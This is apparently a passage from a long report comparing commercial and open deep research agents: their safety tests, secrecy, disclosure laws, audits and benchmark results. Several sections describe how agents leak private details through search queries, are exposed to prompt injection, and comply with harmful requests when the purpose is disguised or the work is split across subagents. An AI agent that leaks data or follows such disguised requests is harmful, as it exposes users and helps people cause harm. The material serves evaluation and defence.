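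The leak rates depend on the eavesdropper. When Claude Opus 4.7 was the eavesdropper on a sample of 100 chains, the rate was 52.0% for the original model and 14.3% after privacy training. The questions are also unusually likely to cause leaks, and the eavesdropper sees every query in order. Gurung and colleagues call the test a stress test and say their simplified harness doesn't represent every commercial system.

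Huang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety*, tested a defence called DeepResearchGuard, which checks the user's request, the plan, the sources and the finished report. Each check can revise a mild problem or, if the problem is severe, stop the request, plan or report. The system refers low-confidence decisions to a person. The test used 828 queries, including harmful requests, harmless ones with similar wording, and badly formed or oversized ones.

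DeepResearchGuard raised the average defence success rate across five models by 16.5 percentage points. With o4-mini, the rate rose from 32.4% to 53.7%, while wrongful refusals fell from 13.7% to 6.5%. Checking the request accounted for more than half of the gain in defence. Checking sources was the weak point, since even the best model detected only 35% of the bad references. Using GPT-5 to run the checks raised the defence success rate to only 62.5%.

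Huang and colleagues measured each check's contribution by adding the checks one at a time. A closed product may well have similar checks, but a tester can't turn them off to find out which ones work.

### Which findings apply to closed products?

A finding about an open agent is more likely to apply to a closed one if it follows from something both have to do. Every deep research agent reads text from outside sources, so every one is exposed to prompt injection. Any agent that combines private files with web searches could leak information through its queries. Commercial agents are therefore unlikely to be immune to either problem.

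The rates are much less likely to carry over. OpenAI's address restriction blocks one data-theft route that an open agent might leave open, and its extra training reduced successful injections in the company's own tests. The rate of query leaks would depend on whether the company had trained its agent to keep private details out of searches. OpenAI's privacy tests cover individuals' personal data, not what the agent's queries reveal.

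The search backend also determines who sees the queries. When Google's agent uses Google Search, its queries stay with a company that already has the user's prompt and files. OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose which search services their agents use, so users can't tell whether another company receives the queries. Researchers could use OpenAI's developer log to run a test like MosaicLeaks on an agent built around a current OpenAI model, but Google's developer agent doesn't provide a comparable log.

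Chen and colleagues' results on refusals are harder to apply. They found similar weaknesses in a second open agent, MiroFlow, and in their Gemini cases, which suggests that WebThinker's design isn't the only cause. Google and Anthropic both describe systems that split research into smaller tasks, and a subagent that sees only one harmless-looking task may have little reason to refuse it. OpenAI trained its agent as a whole and hasn't said that it uses subagents, so there is less reason to expect the same mechanism in its agent.

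Better safety training also seems to shrink the effect. When Chen and colleagues ran WebThinker on GPT-5.4, it complied with 10% of the ordinary harmful requests, compared with 42% on QwQ-32B. But compliance rose to 51% when they disguised the purpose of the requests, so the training was far from sufficient.

They also report a harm score of 1.26 for a commercial-grade agent framework with built-in guardrails, as evidence that it has the same weakness. This score is hard to interpret, because GPT-5.4 on its own scored 1.69 even though the judge found that it refused everything.

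In OpenAI's tests, its agent avoided unsafe content 93% of the time on a version of StrongREJECT that uses known methods of getting around refusals, compared with 99% for o1 and 89% for GPT-4o. WebThinker with QwQ-32B refused only 58% of the plain requests, which should have been easier to refuse. The graders and prompts were different, so the results can't be compared precisely, but OpenAI's safeguards probably made a large difference.

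Outsiders can't tell whether a closed agent does better because its model is safer or because it has a monitor like the one Chen and colleagues built. With that monitor, WebThinker complied with only 5% of requests, although the underlying model was QwQ-32B. A commercial agent could have an equally vulnerable model and still do well in black-box tests. Its users would then depend on a monitor that the company might loosen if it blocked too many ordinary questions.

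## Why companies withhold details, and what laws and auditors can obtain

Companies have not explained most of the secrecy around their AI systems. OpenAI has said why it hides its models' reasoning, and Anthropic has said why it keeps parts of its internal research confidential. But in their main accounts of their deep research agents, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic don't say why they leave out the training tasks, the rubrics or the ranking of search results, so any explanation for those omissions is an inference.

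### Reasons companies have given

The best-known explanation for hiding a model's reasoning is in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the launch post for o1. OpenAI wanted to monitor the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, such as manipulating the user. The model had to reason freely for this to work, so OpenAI couldn't train the reasoning to comply with its policies, and it didn't want to show users reasoning without that training. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage. OpenAI admitted that hiding the reasoning has disadvantages, and said it tries to make up for them by teaching the model to repeat useful ideas in its answer. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, was frustrated that developers pay for reasoning they can't see.

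OpenAI's argument about monitoring is a good reason not to train a model's reasoning to look acceptable, but a weaker reason to hide that reasoning from everyone outside the company. Safety researchers could read it under an agreement without affecting how OpenAI trains the model. The argument also doesn't apply to search queries, which OpenAI already gives to developers.

Anthropic's reason is more plainly commercial. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, explained in a letter to a UK parliamentary committee why the company had removed information from a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could speed up other developers' work, White wrote (*METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, 2026). The report was about Anthropic's internal research, not Claude Research, but the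 same reason could easily apply to how Anthropic trains its agents.

Some companies have given more mundane reasons. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, asked 23 AI developers to report on their own practices. One that declined said its team was too busy. Another said this kind of transparency didn't suit a company that sells to businesses, and a third said it didn't consider itself an AI developer. Documenting a deep research agent would take considerable staff time, since a company would have to revise the documentation with every update.

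Other motives are plausible, though none of the three companies is known to have given them for its research agent:

- A contract with a search supplier might forbid a company from naming it.
- A detailed list of training data might invite copyright lawsuits. Anthropic has already settled one such case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion.
- Website owners could use published ranking rules to push their pages into the agent's results.

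### The case for secrecy

The commercial argument for withholding details assumes that they are valuable to rivals, and some surely are. Another company that had OpenAI's browsing tasks and rubrics could skip much of the work of building its own.

The harness seems to be worth less. Anthropic has published much of the workflow behind Claude Research. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, both mainly coding agents, among the products with a public harness. OpenAI and Google presumably wouldn't have released these if a harness alone gave rivals a large advantage. The name of the model behind a product is worth even less. Most secrets also lose value with age. A rival would probably learn less today from the training of o3-deep-research, which OpenAI has retired, than it would have in early 2025. But the training tasks could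 still be valuable if OpenAI still uses them to train newer models.

A second argument is that publication makes copying easier. The main worry is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. The terms of service of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all restrict the use of their models' outputs to develop competing models. Even so, OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled its models.

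Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) made a much more detailed accusation. It said three Chinese companies had violated Anthropic's terms by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges | What the prompts targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading against rubrics, and "censorship-safe" alternatives to politically sensitive questions |
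| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use and orchestration |

Some of these targets are skills that a deep research agent needs. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. Neither company would have needed these workarounds if Anthropic had made the full reasoning public. Their attempts are good evidence that the reasoning is valuable to rivals and that hiding it makes copying harder.

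But hiding it didn't prevent the copying. According to Anthropic, the companies got what they wanted by sending huge numbers of prompts, and didn't need to know how Anthropic had built its products. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A change log or the number of subagents in Claude Research would have helped them very little. The threat of distillation is therefore a much stronger reason to withhold the full reasoning than to withhold version names or test settings.

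Outsiders can't easily check the accusation. Fortune (2026) reported it as an allegation. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from industry partners, but it hasn't published that evidence. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, because it supports restricting exports of advanced chips to China and argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for doing so.

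Publishing OpenAI's blocklist could also help attackers, who could put malicious instructions on a site that isn't on it. This is a good reason to keep the entries private. But testers mainly need to know whether the list changed between two tests, and OpenAI could tell them that without naming any site.

Confidential access for researchers doesn't replace publication, though a company could argue that it does. Only the few evaluators the company chooses get this access, and even they may not be free to publish what they learn. The academic teams who have found invented links, leaked test answers and harmful reports did so using ordinary access, and confidential access for others doesn't help them.

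### The case for disclosure

Wan and colleagues argue that transparency helps people hold AI companies to account, reduce harm and promote competition. Promoting competition conflicts with the commercial case for secrecy, because a detail that helps a rival hurts the company that publishes it, though it could also give customers a better or cheaper alternative. Anthropic would reply that the alternative may be less safe, since it expects that models made by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This concern is serious for a model's dangerous abilities but much less so for a research agent's change log.

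The case for disclosure depends on which details outsiders need. The table lists some that would help with the problems testers have had. No company has published an estimate of what these details are worth, so the last column gives a rough judgement.

| What a tester wants to know | What the company could provide | Likely value to a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Does an old score still apply? | A dated version name and a notice of each change | Very low |
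| Did the test use the product's normal settings? | The reasoning effort and any limit on tool calls | Low |
| Why did a run miss a source? | A log of queries, results and opened pages | Moderate, because a rival could train on many such logs |
| How much does the search backend contribute? | An option to search a fixed set of pages instead | Low |
| What would the model do without its safeguards? | Supervised access to that version | Low, if the tester keeps it confidential |
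| How did training produce the agent's skills? | The training tasks, rubrics and rewards | High |

The table leaves out source code because testers can do most of this work without it. The harness code would show how the company passes notes between subagents, but not why the model ignored a particular page. Code is more useful for rebuilding the agent, but even then it doesn't include the model's training or the search index. Companies could therefore give testers most of what they need without releasing what rivals most want.

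OpenAI's developer log is a partial example. OpenAI seems to have judged it acceptable to show developers the agent's actions, but not its full reasoning.

Laws and independent audits matter more if companies won't disclose enough voluntarily. Two surveys suggest that voluntary disclosure is patchy, especially on safety and training.

### What two surveys of disclosure found

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how much they disclose about their main models. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues drew up 100 yes-or-no indicators covering how a company builds its model, the model itself, and how people use it. Seven companies submitted their own reports. The researchers compiled reports for another six from public documents, with help from an AI agent. Two people scored every indicator separately, agreed 89.4% of the time, and settled their disagreements by discussion.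 Companies could then contest their scores.

The 13 companies in the index averaged 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were in the middle group, which averaged 36. OpenAI and Anthropic each met at most three of the 34 indicators on the resources used to build a model, such as data and computing power. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so testers can't rule out memorised answers.

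The average had been 58 in 2024, and Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has deteriorated. Part of the fall probably comes from changes to the index. They kept only nine indicators unchanged, added 55 new ones and made several others stricter. They also scored some companies for the first time, and only half as many companies submitted reports as in 2024. But some companies also stopped disclosing information they had previously shared. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

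Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest companies want to avoid ranking very low but have little to gain from ranking very high. The top three companies sell mainly to businesses, which may be more likely to ask for documentation. Releasing a model's weights didn't guarantee openness about anything else, since DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba released the weights of their models in the index but averaged only 30.

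The 2025 AI Agent Index covers products instead of models. Staufer and colleagues began with 95 candidates, found with the help of ChatGPT deep research and the research modes of Claude and Gemini. They selected 30 widely used agents and recorded 45 pieces of information about each, using public sources and emails from the companies. A second person checked every entry. They didn't test the agents. Companies had four weeks to send corrections, but only four of the 30 gave substantive comments.

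The 2025 AI Agent Index found no information for 227 of its 1,350 entries (17%), including 135 of the 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact (56%). It found no results from the company's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four agents had their own system cards (ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use), and none of the four is a dedicated deep research product.

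Users could see more about what the agents did than about how companies had tested them. Ten agents showed their reasoning and detailed traces of their actions, and six summarized their reasoning without detailed records of tool use. Another 12 had no usage monitoring or only told users when they reached a limit.

An empty entry in the Agent Index doesn't prove that a company did no safety testing, because Staufer and colleagues could have missed documents and companies may not publish all their tests. The index also treats deep research as a mode within a larger product, so a good entry for ChatGPT or Claude may be weak evidence about its research mode. OpenAI's 2025 system card for deep research, for example, isn't among the four system cards that the index counts.

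### What the laws require

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have laws that require developers of advanced AI to disclose some information. These laws mainly cover models and severe risks, so they rarely require companies to disclose the workflow of a particular product.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and describes the role of outside evaluators. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the law protects whistleblowers.

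SB 53 requires a developer to publish the report no later than the model's release. If the law had applied in February 2025, it might have prevented the 23-day gap between the launch of OpenAI's agent and its system card. That would have depended on whether the early version of o3 was large enough for the law to cover, and whether its training in browsing made it a new or substantially modified model. New prompts, extra subagents or a different search service probably wouldn't require a report.

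SB 53 also lets developers redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security. They must describe the redactions, justify them as far as they can, and keep the unredacted information for five years. Readers would learn that something is missing, but may not learn enough to judge how important it is.

Starting January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An invented citation wouldn't qualify as a critical safety incident, though a dangerous failure by a research agent might.

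Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028. Auditors may see internal documents that the public can't, but they will probably focus on how a company manages severe risks, not on how its research agent chooses sources.

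The EU's AI Act comes closest to covering the workflow. It requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content and to keep technical documentation on the model's design, training and data, which they must give to the EU's AI Office on request. If the Act classes a model as posing systemic risk, the developer must also document, where applicable, how software components feed into one another. That could include parts of a research harness, but the wording is general and the duty applies to the model, not to each product built on it.

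Under the same Act, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself in some circumstances, and can request access through a programming interface or to source code. Officials must protect trade secrets, so a regulator could learn a good deal about a commercial agent without outside researchers learning any of it.

The Act also requires developers to give information to other companies that build on their models. This does little to make ChatGPT deep research, Gemini Deep Research or Claude Research more transparent, because the company behind each product uses its own models.

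### METR's access to Anthropic

Evaluators can sometimes get more information than the law requires companies to disclose, if a company agrees to give them access. For example, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It didn't study Claude Research, but the terms of METR's access are relevant to anyone who wants to audit a research agent.

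According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

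METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It wouldn't have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

METR could publish some of its evidence, including an analysis of benchmark scores that gave a rate of 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). But Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic told METR it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

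METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. Much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

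The access was still valuable, partly because METR could compare Anthropic's public and private statements. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two seemed plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Someone who had read only the public report would have had much less reason to suspect this.

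Access didn't stop METR from criticising Anthropic either. In a May 2026 review of an earlier risk report, METR (2026) judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. It objected partly that a staff survey cited in the report had too small a sample and poorly framed questions.

The terms of METR's access to AI companies' models vary by project. For a report on several companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR read their internal models' reasoning. The companies decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's summary. OpenAI has therefore let METR read the kind of reasoning it hides from users. For a shorter evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) could see the model's reasoning for ten business days, and Anthropic could review and edit the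 summary before METR approved the final text.

A similar arrangement could work well for deep research agents. An auditor could read complete traces, replace the search backend with stored pages and test the model without its safeguards. It could then publish error rates and the causes of failures without revealing rubrics or ranking rules. But METR's assessment of Anthropic took roughly 28 weeks of one person's work. Few evaluators could repeat that for every update to three products, so readers would still need version notices to know when an audit was out of date.

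Confidential access also raises the question of who else may check the auditor's work. On November 27, 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about METR's assessment and asked for the unredacted version. White refused in the letter of December 4, but accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied the same day that commercial sensitivity might justify not publishing the material, but didn't prevent Anthropic from showing it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

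## Open copies of the workflow

Developers can copy what a commercial agent visibly does without the company's permission. They write an open harness that plans, searches, reads and writes, then run it on an existing model. This is the cheapest way to reproduce a deep research agent because it requires no training. How well the copy works depends on how much of the original agent's skill comes from its harness.

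### Hugging Face's 24-hour copy

The best-known copy is from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. Its *Open-source DeepResearch* (2025) appeared on February 4, two days after OpenAI launched its agent, and presented a version that a team had built in about 24 hours. The team reasoned that powerful language models were already freely available but that OpenAI had disclosed little about the framework around its own model, so it set out to build one.

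The team used smolagents, Hugging Face's own library for building agents. The team also borrowed, with few changes, a text-only web browser and a tool for reading various kinds of text file from Magentic-One, an agent by Microsoft Research.

Hugging Face's main design choice was to have its agent write its actions as code. In many harnesses, the model requests a tool by writing a short message in a structured format called JSON, and the software makes that one call and returns the result. Hugging Face's agent instead writes Python code, which can call several tools, repeat a step for every item in a list and store results for later. Four parallel streams of five actions each would take 20 JSON messages but only one piece of code. Hugging Face cites Wang and others (2024), who found that code took 30% fewer steps on average.

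The team tested the agent on GAIA's public validation questions, then tested the same setup with JSON actions. The table compares the agent's scores with those of other systems at the time. The earlier record is from *Agents Go Deep*, a deeplearning.ai news item.

| System | GAIA score |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face's agent, JSON actions | 33% |
| Magentic-One | About 46% |
| Hugging Face's agent, code actions | 55.15% |
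| Best system before OpenAI's | 63.64% |
| OpenAI's agent, one attempt per question | 67.36% |
| OpenAI's agent, consensus of 64 attempts | 72.57% |

Hugging Face's agent got 91 of the 165 validation questions right. Its 22-point gain from using code instead of JSON is too large to be chance (the 95% confidence interval is roughly 12 to 33 points). But the JSON version scored 13 points below Magentic-One, whose tools it borrowed, so it was probably not a very good JSON agent, and the benefit of code over a well-tuned one may be smaller.

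The 12-point gap to OpenAI's single-attempt score is less certain, with an interval of about 2 to 23 points. Aymeric Roucher, who helped build the agent, thought it mainly needed better web browsing. There is some support for this in GAIA, where one question asks which fruits in a 2008 painting were also on an ocean liner's breakfast menu in October 1949. A text-only browser can't display the painting.

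The copy was less open than its name suggests. Roucher told Ars Technica that the agent "worked well" with OpenAI's o1, according to Futurism. Anyone could read and change the harness, but the model it used for reasoning belonged to OpenAI, whose product the team was copying.

It was also only a partial copy of a deep research agent. GAIA asks for short answers, and the agent does little to document longer ones. In the DeepResearchGym tests, its reports had almost no citations. Roucher said it wasn't a production app, and some people who tried the public demo couldn't get an answer. In one case, the run had grown to 419,624 tokens, over three times what the model could accept.

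### The same agent with other models

Because the harness is public, other researchers could test it with different models. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes a Princeton-led project that runs many combinations of models and harnesses on the same benchmarks and publishes the logs. The project's results page *HF Open Deep Research* gives GAIA scores for Hugging Face's agent with 15 models or model settings, ranging from 19.39% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 62.80% with GPT-5. Even with GPT-5, which was released six months after OpenAI's agent, the copy fell slightly short of that agent's original 67.36%.

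The project also ran GAIA with its own general-purpose harness, which also uses smolagents. The table shows some of the models it tested in both, with figures from *Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025)* and *GAIA Benchmark*.

| Model | Hugging Face's agent | Princeton's general-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.91% | 74.55% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high reasoning | 35.76% | 64.24% |
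| o4-mini, low reasoning | 47.88% | 58.18% |
| o4-mini, high reasoning | 55.76% | 54.55% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.48% | 36.36% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored almost 44 points higher in Princeton's agent than in Hugging Face's, and its run cost $178 instead of $452. o4-mini at high reasoning gained nothing from the change. As a result, o4-mini looks much better at research than Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Hugging Face's agent and much worse in Princeton's.

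Some of the low scores probably come from faults rather than from a worse way of doing research. In Hugging Face's agent, Claude Opus 4 scored 57.58%, but its successor, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 28.48%. The newer model is unlikely to have been half as capable. Kapoor and colleagues warn that harnesses can fail silently, which makes a model look worse than it is. Each result also comes from a single run, so small differences in the table mean little.

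An open harness doesn't make such scores permanently repeatable either. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replaced a model's weights without notice while keeping the same API endpoint. OpenAI is also about to shut down the version of GPT-5 that gave Hugging Face's agent its best result.

### Four other open harnesses

Some open research agents are older than the commercial ones. *Agents Go Deep* dates GPT Researcher's web search to 2023, before Google or OpenAI launched a deep research product. In GPT Researcher's documented basic version, a planner writes a set of questions, execution agents gather material on each one, and a publisher combines their summaries into a report. A newer deep research mode branches from each topic into subtopics, to a depth the user sets. It takes about five minutes and costs about $0.40 with o3-mini, compared with Google's estimate of $1 to $3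 for its standard agent.

GPT Researcher's developers assume that reading more sites and choosing the most frequent information makes errors very unlikely. This is true only if the sites' errors are independent. If 15 of 20 pages copied the same wrong figure from one press release, the most frequent figure would be wrong.

David Zhang's *deep-research* (dzhng on GitHub) is simpler. It asks the user follow-up questions and then searches in rounds. After each round, the model uses what it has learned to write new queries. According to the README, the user sets the breadth (how many queries run at each level) and the depth (how many levels there are). A fixed program therefore controls much of the research, while the model decides what to search for.

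LangChain's *Open Deep Research* is closer to Claude Research. A model first clarifies the request and condenses the conversation into a brief. A supervisor then divides the brief among subagents and orders more research if their findings aren't enough. Each subagent cleans up its findings before returning them, so the supervisor doesn't have to read raw web pages and failed tool calls. Finally, one model call writes the whole report.

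In an earlier design, LangChain had subagents write sections of the report in parallel. This was fast, but the sections didn't fit together, so LangChain now uses subagents only for research. It also tried a single agent on a question comparing how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind approach AI safety. The agent had to keep three lines of research in one context, and agents that did this tended to search each topic less deeply.

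The design draws partly on what companies disclosed. LangChain cites OpenAI's point that users rarely give enough context and Anthropic's findings on subagents and token use.

ByteDance's *DeerFlow* began as a deep research framework. Version 2.0, launched on February 28, 2026, is a rewrite for general work that coordinates subagents, long-term memory and isolated environments for running code. The original remains available as version 1.x, but active development has moved to 2.0. The two versions share no code, so a paper that reports a score for "DeerFlow" without a version number could mean either program.

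The table compares the four harnesses.

| | GPT Researcher | Zhang's deep-research | LangChain's Open Deep Research | DeerFlow 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where planning happens | A planner writes the research questions | The model writes queries within a fixed search tree | A supervisor plans and revises | A lead agent divides the task |
| Subagents | Yes, for gathering information | No, only parallel searches | Yes, for research only | Yes |
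| Logging | Tracks sources, with optional full tracing through LangSmith | Langfuse added tracing in a modified copy | Can use LangSmith, LangChain's tracing service | Stores the status of each run |
| Models and search | OpenAI and Tavily by default, other models possible | A model service and Firecrawl | The user's choice of both | Many models, including local ones, with extendable tools |
| State in 2026 | Active, with updates in May | Last active in April | Still in use in a November benchmark | Active, but no longer mainly a research agent |

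The dates for the first two projects come from directory pages, What's Trending in AI's *GPT Researcher* (2026) and MeshKore's entry for deep-research. These dates show that somebody was still changing the code, but they don't show that the agents still work well.

Tavily and Firecrawl are paid services that search the web or extract text from pages. A developer who uses them with an open harness can't find out why the service ranked one page above another, because the search backend is closed. But the harness receives the search results directly, so the developer can save all of them, including those the agent ignored, which isn't possible with OpenAI's developer log.

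Developers can run a fully local version. VentureBeat reports that DeerFlow 2.0 can use models through Ollama, a program that runs them on the user's computer, and GPT Researcher can work with local models and documents. This gives developers much more control over test conditions, although a model small enough for an ordinary computer will usually be weaker.

### Improving an open agent on BrowseComp

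*Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025) tested a much more basic program by the developer Nick Camara. It is also called Open Deep Research but is unrelated to Hugging Face's and LangChain's agents. The program turns the user's question into a single search query, opens the top result and answers from that page. It was unlikely to do well on BrowseComp because it searches so little.

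Running all of BrowseComp is expensive for a university lab, so the researchers selected 120 of its questions with a similar mix of topics. They used 60 to develop an improved agent, ODR+, and kept the other 60 for testing. ODR+ and the original agent both used GPT-4o-mini.

ODR+ has three additions:

- It extracts specific constraints from the question, such as dates and places, and turns them into smaller questions.
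- It searches in up to six rounds, and uses what it finds to add new questions or stop.
- It gives its answer in the format that BrowseComp requires, with an explanation, a short exact answer and a confidence score.

Because search results are unstable, the second addition has ODR+ submit each query three times and read the three pages that appear most often.

Camara's agent got none of the 60 test questions right, while ODR+ got six (10%). ODR+ scored 20% on the development questions. The researchers acknowledge that they may have fitted the design too closely to those questions, but chance could also explain the difference because the sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the test score is about 5% to 20%. ODR+ also had only three and a half minutes per question and ran out of time on 15 of the 60.

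To see which additions helped, the researchers removed them one at a time and tested each version on 20 of the test questions. The complete agent got five right. It got one right without the smaller questions, one without the adaptive planning, and none without the structured answer.

These results suggest that all three changes helped, but 20 questions are too few to rank them. The 20 questions also seem unusually favourable to the complete agent. If its answers came from the main test, five of its six successes fell within a random third of the questions, which would happen by chance only about 1.3% of the time. If the researchers ran the agent again for this comparison, it may have done better on the second run.

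The comparison with commercial products is doubtful because the answer format affects the score so much. Claude's and Gemini's research agents also scored 0% on the 60 test questions, and the researchers conclude that ODR+ outperformed them. But they noticed that the commercial agents often wrote long reports where BrowseComp requires a short answer. ODR+ itself scored zero without its structured answer, so formatting might account for much of the difference, and the test doesn't show that ODR+ was better at finding information.

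OpenAI's own agent is a better comparison for research skill, although Allabadi and colleagues couldn't test it themselves. They cite OpenAI's results on the full BrowseComp benchmark, where the agent's score rose from about 10% to 51.5% as it used more computation. They list the agent's model as GPT-4o, but it ran on an early version of o3. The gap between 10% and 51.5% therefore reflects a much stronger model and more computation, as well as OpenAI's training and harness.

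### Does the skill come from the harness or the training?

OpenAI says it used reinforcement learning to train its agent to plan, search and backtrack. If so, a developer who copies only the visible steps might miss the most important part. A harness can prompt a model to search again when evidence is missing, but the model still has to detect the gap and write a better query. Training can improve both abilities without adding a component that outsiders could see and copy.

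BrowseComp results offer some evidence that training matters. According to Allabadi and colleagues, most of the systems in OpenAI's original tests scored below 10%, while its deep research agent reached about 50%. The agent's advantage on GAIA was much smaller, at less than four points over the previous record. This makes sense if training matters most when an answer is hard to find and the agent has to persist through many failed searches. But the systems also differed in their base models and the amount of computation they used.

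Langfuse (2025), which makes software for tracing agents, also noticed a difference when it ran Zhang's deep-research and compared it with commercial products. It recommended Zhang's program to people who wanted transparency, low cost and code that was easy to change. But it judged the reasoning of OpenAI's agent "significantly stronger", and attributed this to o3 and the extra training. The comparison was informal, and Langfuse had no way to test that explanation.

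There is also good evidence that harnesses matter. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models in three harnesses, with three attempts at each question. The first harness was a simple loop that alternated between reasoning and action. The second had the model write a complete plan before acting. The third had the same model play a planner, an actor who carries out the steps, and a rater who checks progress.

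On GAIA's second difficulty level, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in the simple loop and 84% with the three roles. These figures exclude runs affected by a software fault. Counting those runs as failures reduces the gap from 28 points to 14. The best and worst harnesses were 17 points apart for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6 for GPT-5.5.

Part of these gains may come from tools, because the simple loop had a different web tool from the other two harnesses and no text editor. The two structured harnesses had identical tools, so the difference between them is easier to interpret. Gemini scored 86.0% when it planned everything first and 75.2% with the three roles, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. Starace also turned off the models' extended reasoning, and models that reason at length before acting might depend less on a harness that makes them plan.

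Claude Opus 4.7 had the largest gap of the three Claude models at the second level, although Starace had predicted that better models would depend less on the harness. Better models therefore won't necessarily make the harness unimportant.

A harness can also make a large difference to longer reports. *DRBench Pro* (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash in LangChain's harness and in one of the researchers' own. The model scored 57.11 in LangChain's harness, nearly 12 points higher than in the other and ahead of OpenAI's o3-deep-research, which scored 52.15. The comparison covered only 24 cases, and the DeepSeek model is much newer than OpenAI's, so the result doesn't show that the harness made up for missing training. Still, it shows that an open harness with a downloadable model can now compete with the 2025 version of a trained commercial agent.

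On GAIA, combinations of harnesses and commercial models have scored well above OpenAI's 2025 result of 67.36%. Steel.dev lists Lenovo's Lemon Agent, which uses GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro together, at 88.37%. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI's comes from the public validation set and Lemon Agent's comes from the official leaderboard, which uses separate questions with hidden answers. Because Lemon Agent combines three models, it's also impossible to tell which one was responsible for the score.

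Most of these experiments compare one harness with another, and a large gain may only mean that the first harness was bad. Anthropic's comparison of a team of agents with a single agent is also inconclusive, because Anthropic doesn't report controlling for token use. To compare the effects of the harness and training, researchers would need to test ordinary o3 and the version that OpenAI trained for research, each in OpenAI's harness and in a good open one, and only OpenAI could run all four combinations.

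The nearest public comparison is a misleading measure of how much training helped. Ordinary o3 scored 32.73% in Hugging Face's agent, about 35 points less than OpenAI's trained version scored in OpenAI's own harness. But the smaller o4-mini scored up to 55.76% in Hugging Face's agent, so part of the gap is probably due to o3 being a poor fit for that harness.

The division between harness and training has also become less clear since early 2025, because companies now train many general models to use tools. An open harness that calls one of these models benefits from that training without reproducing it. The harness's developers can change every prompt and record every search, but they can't find out which tasks trained the model to keep searching. They also lose that skill if the company withdraws the model.

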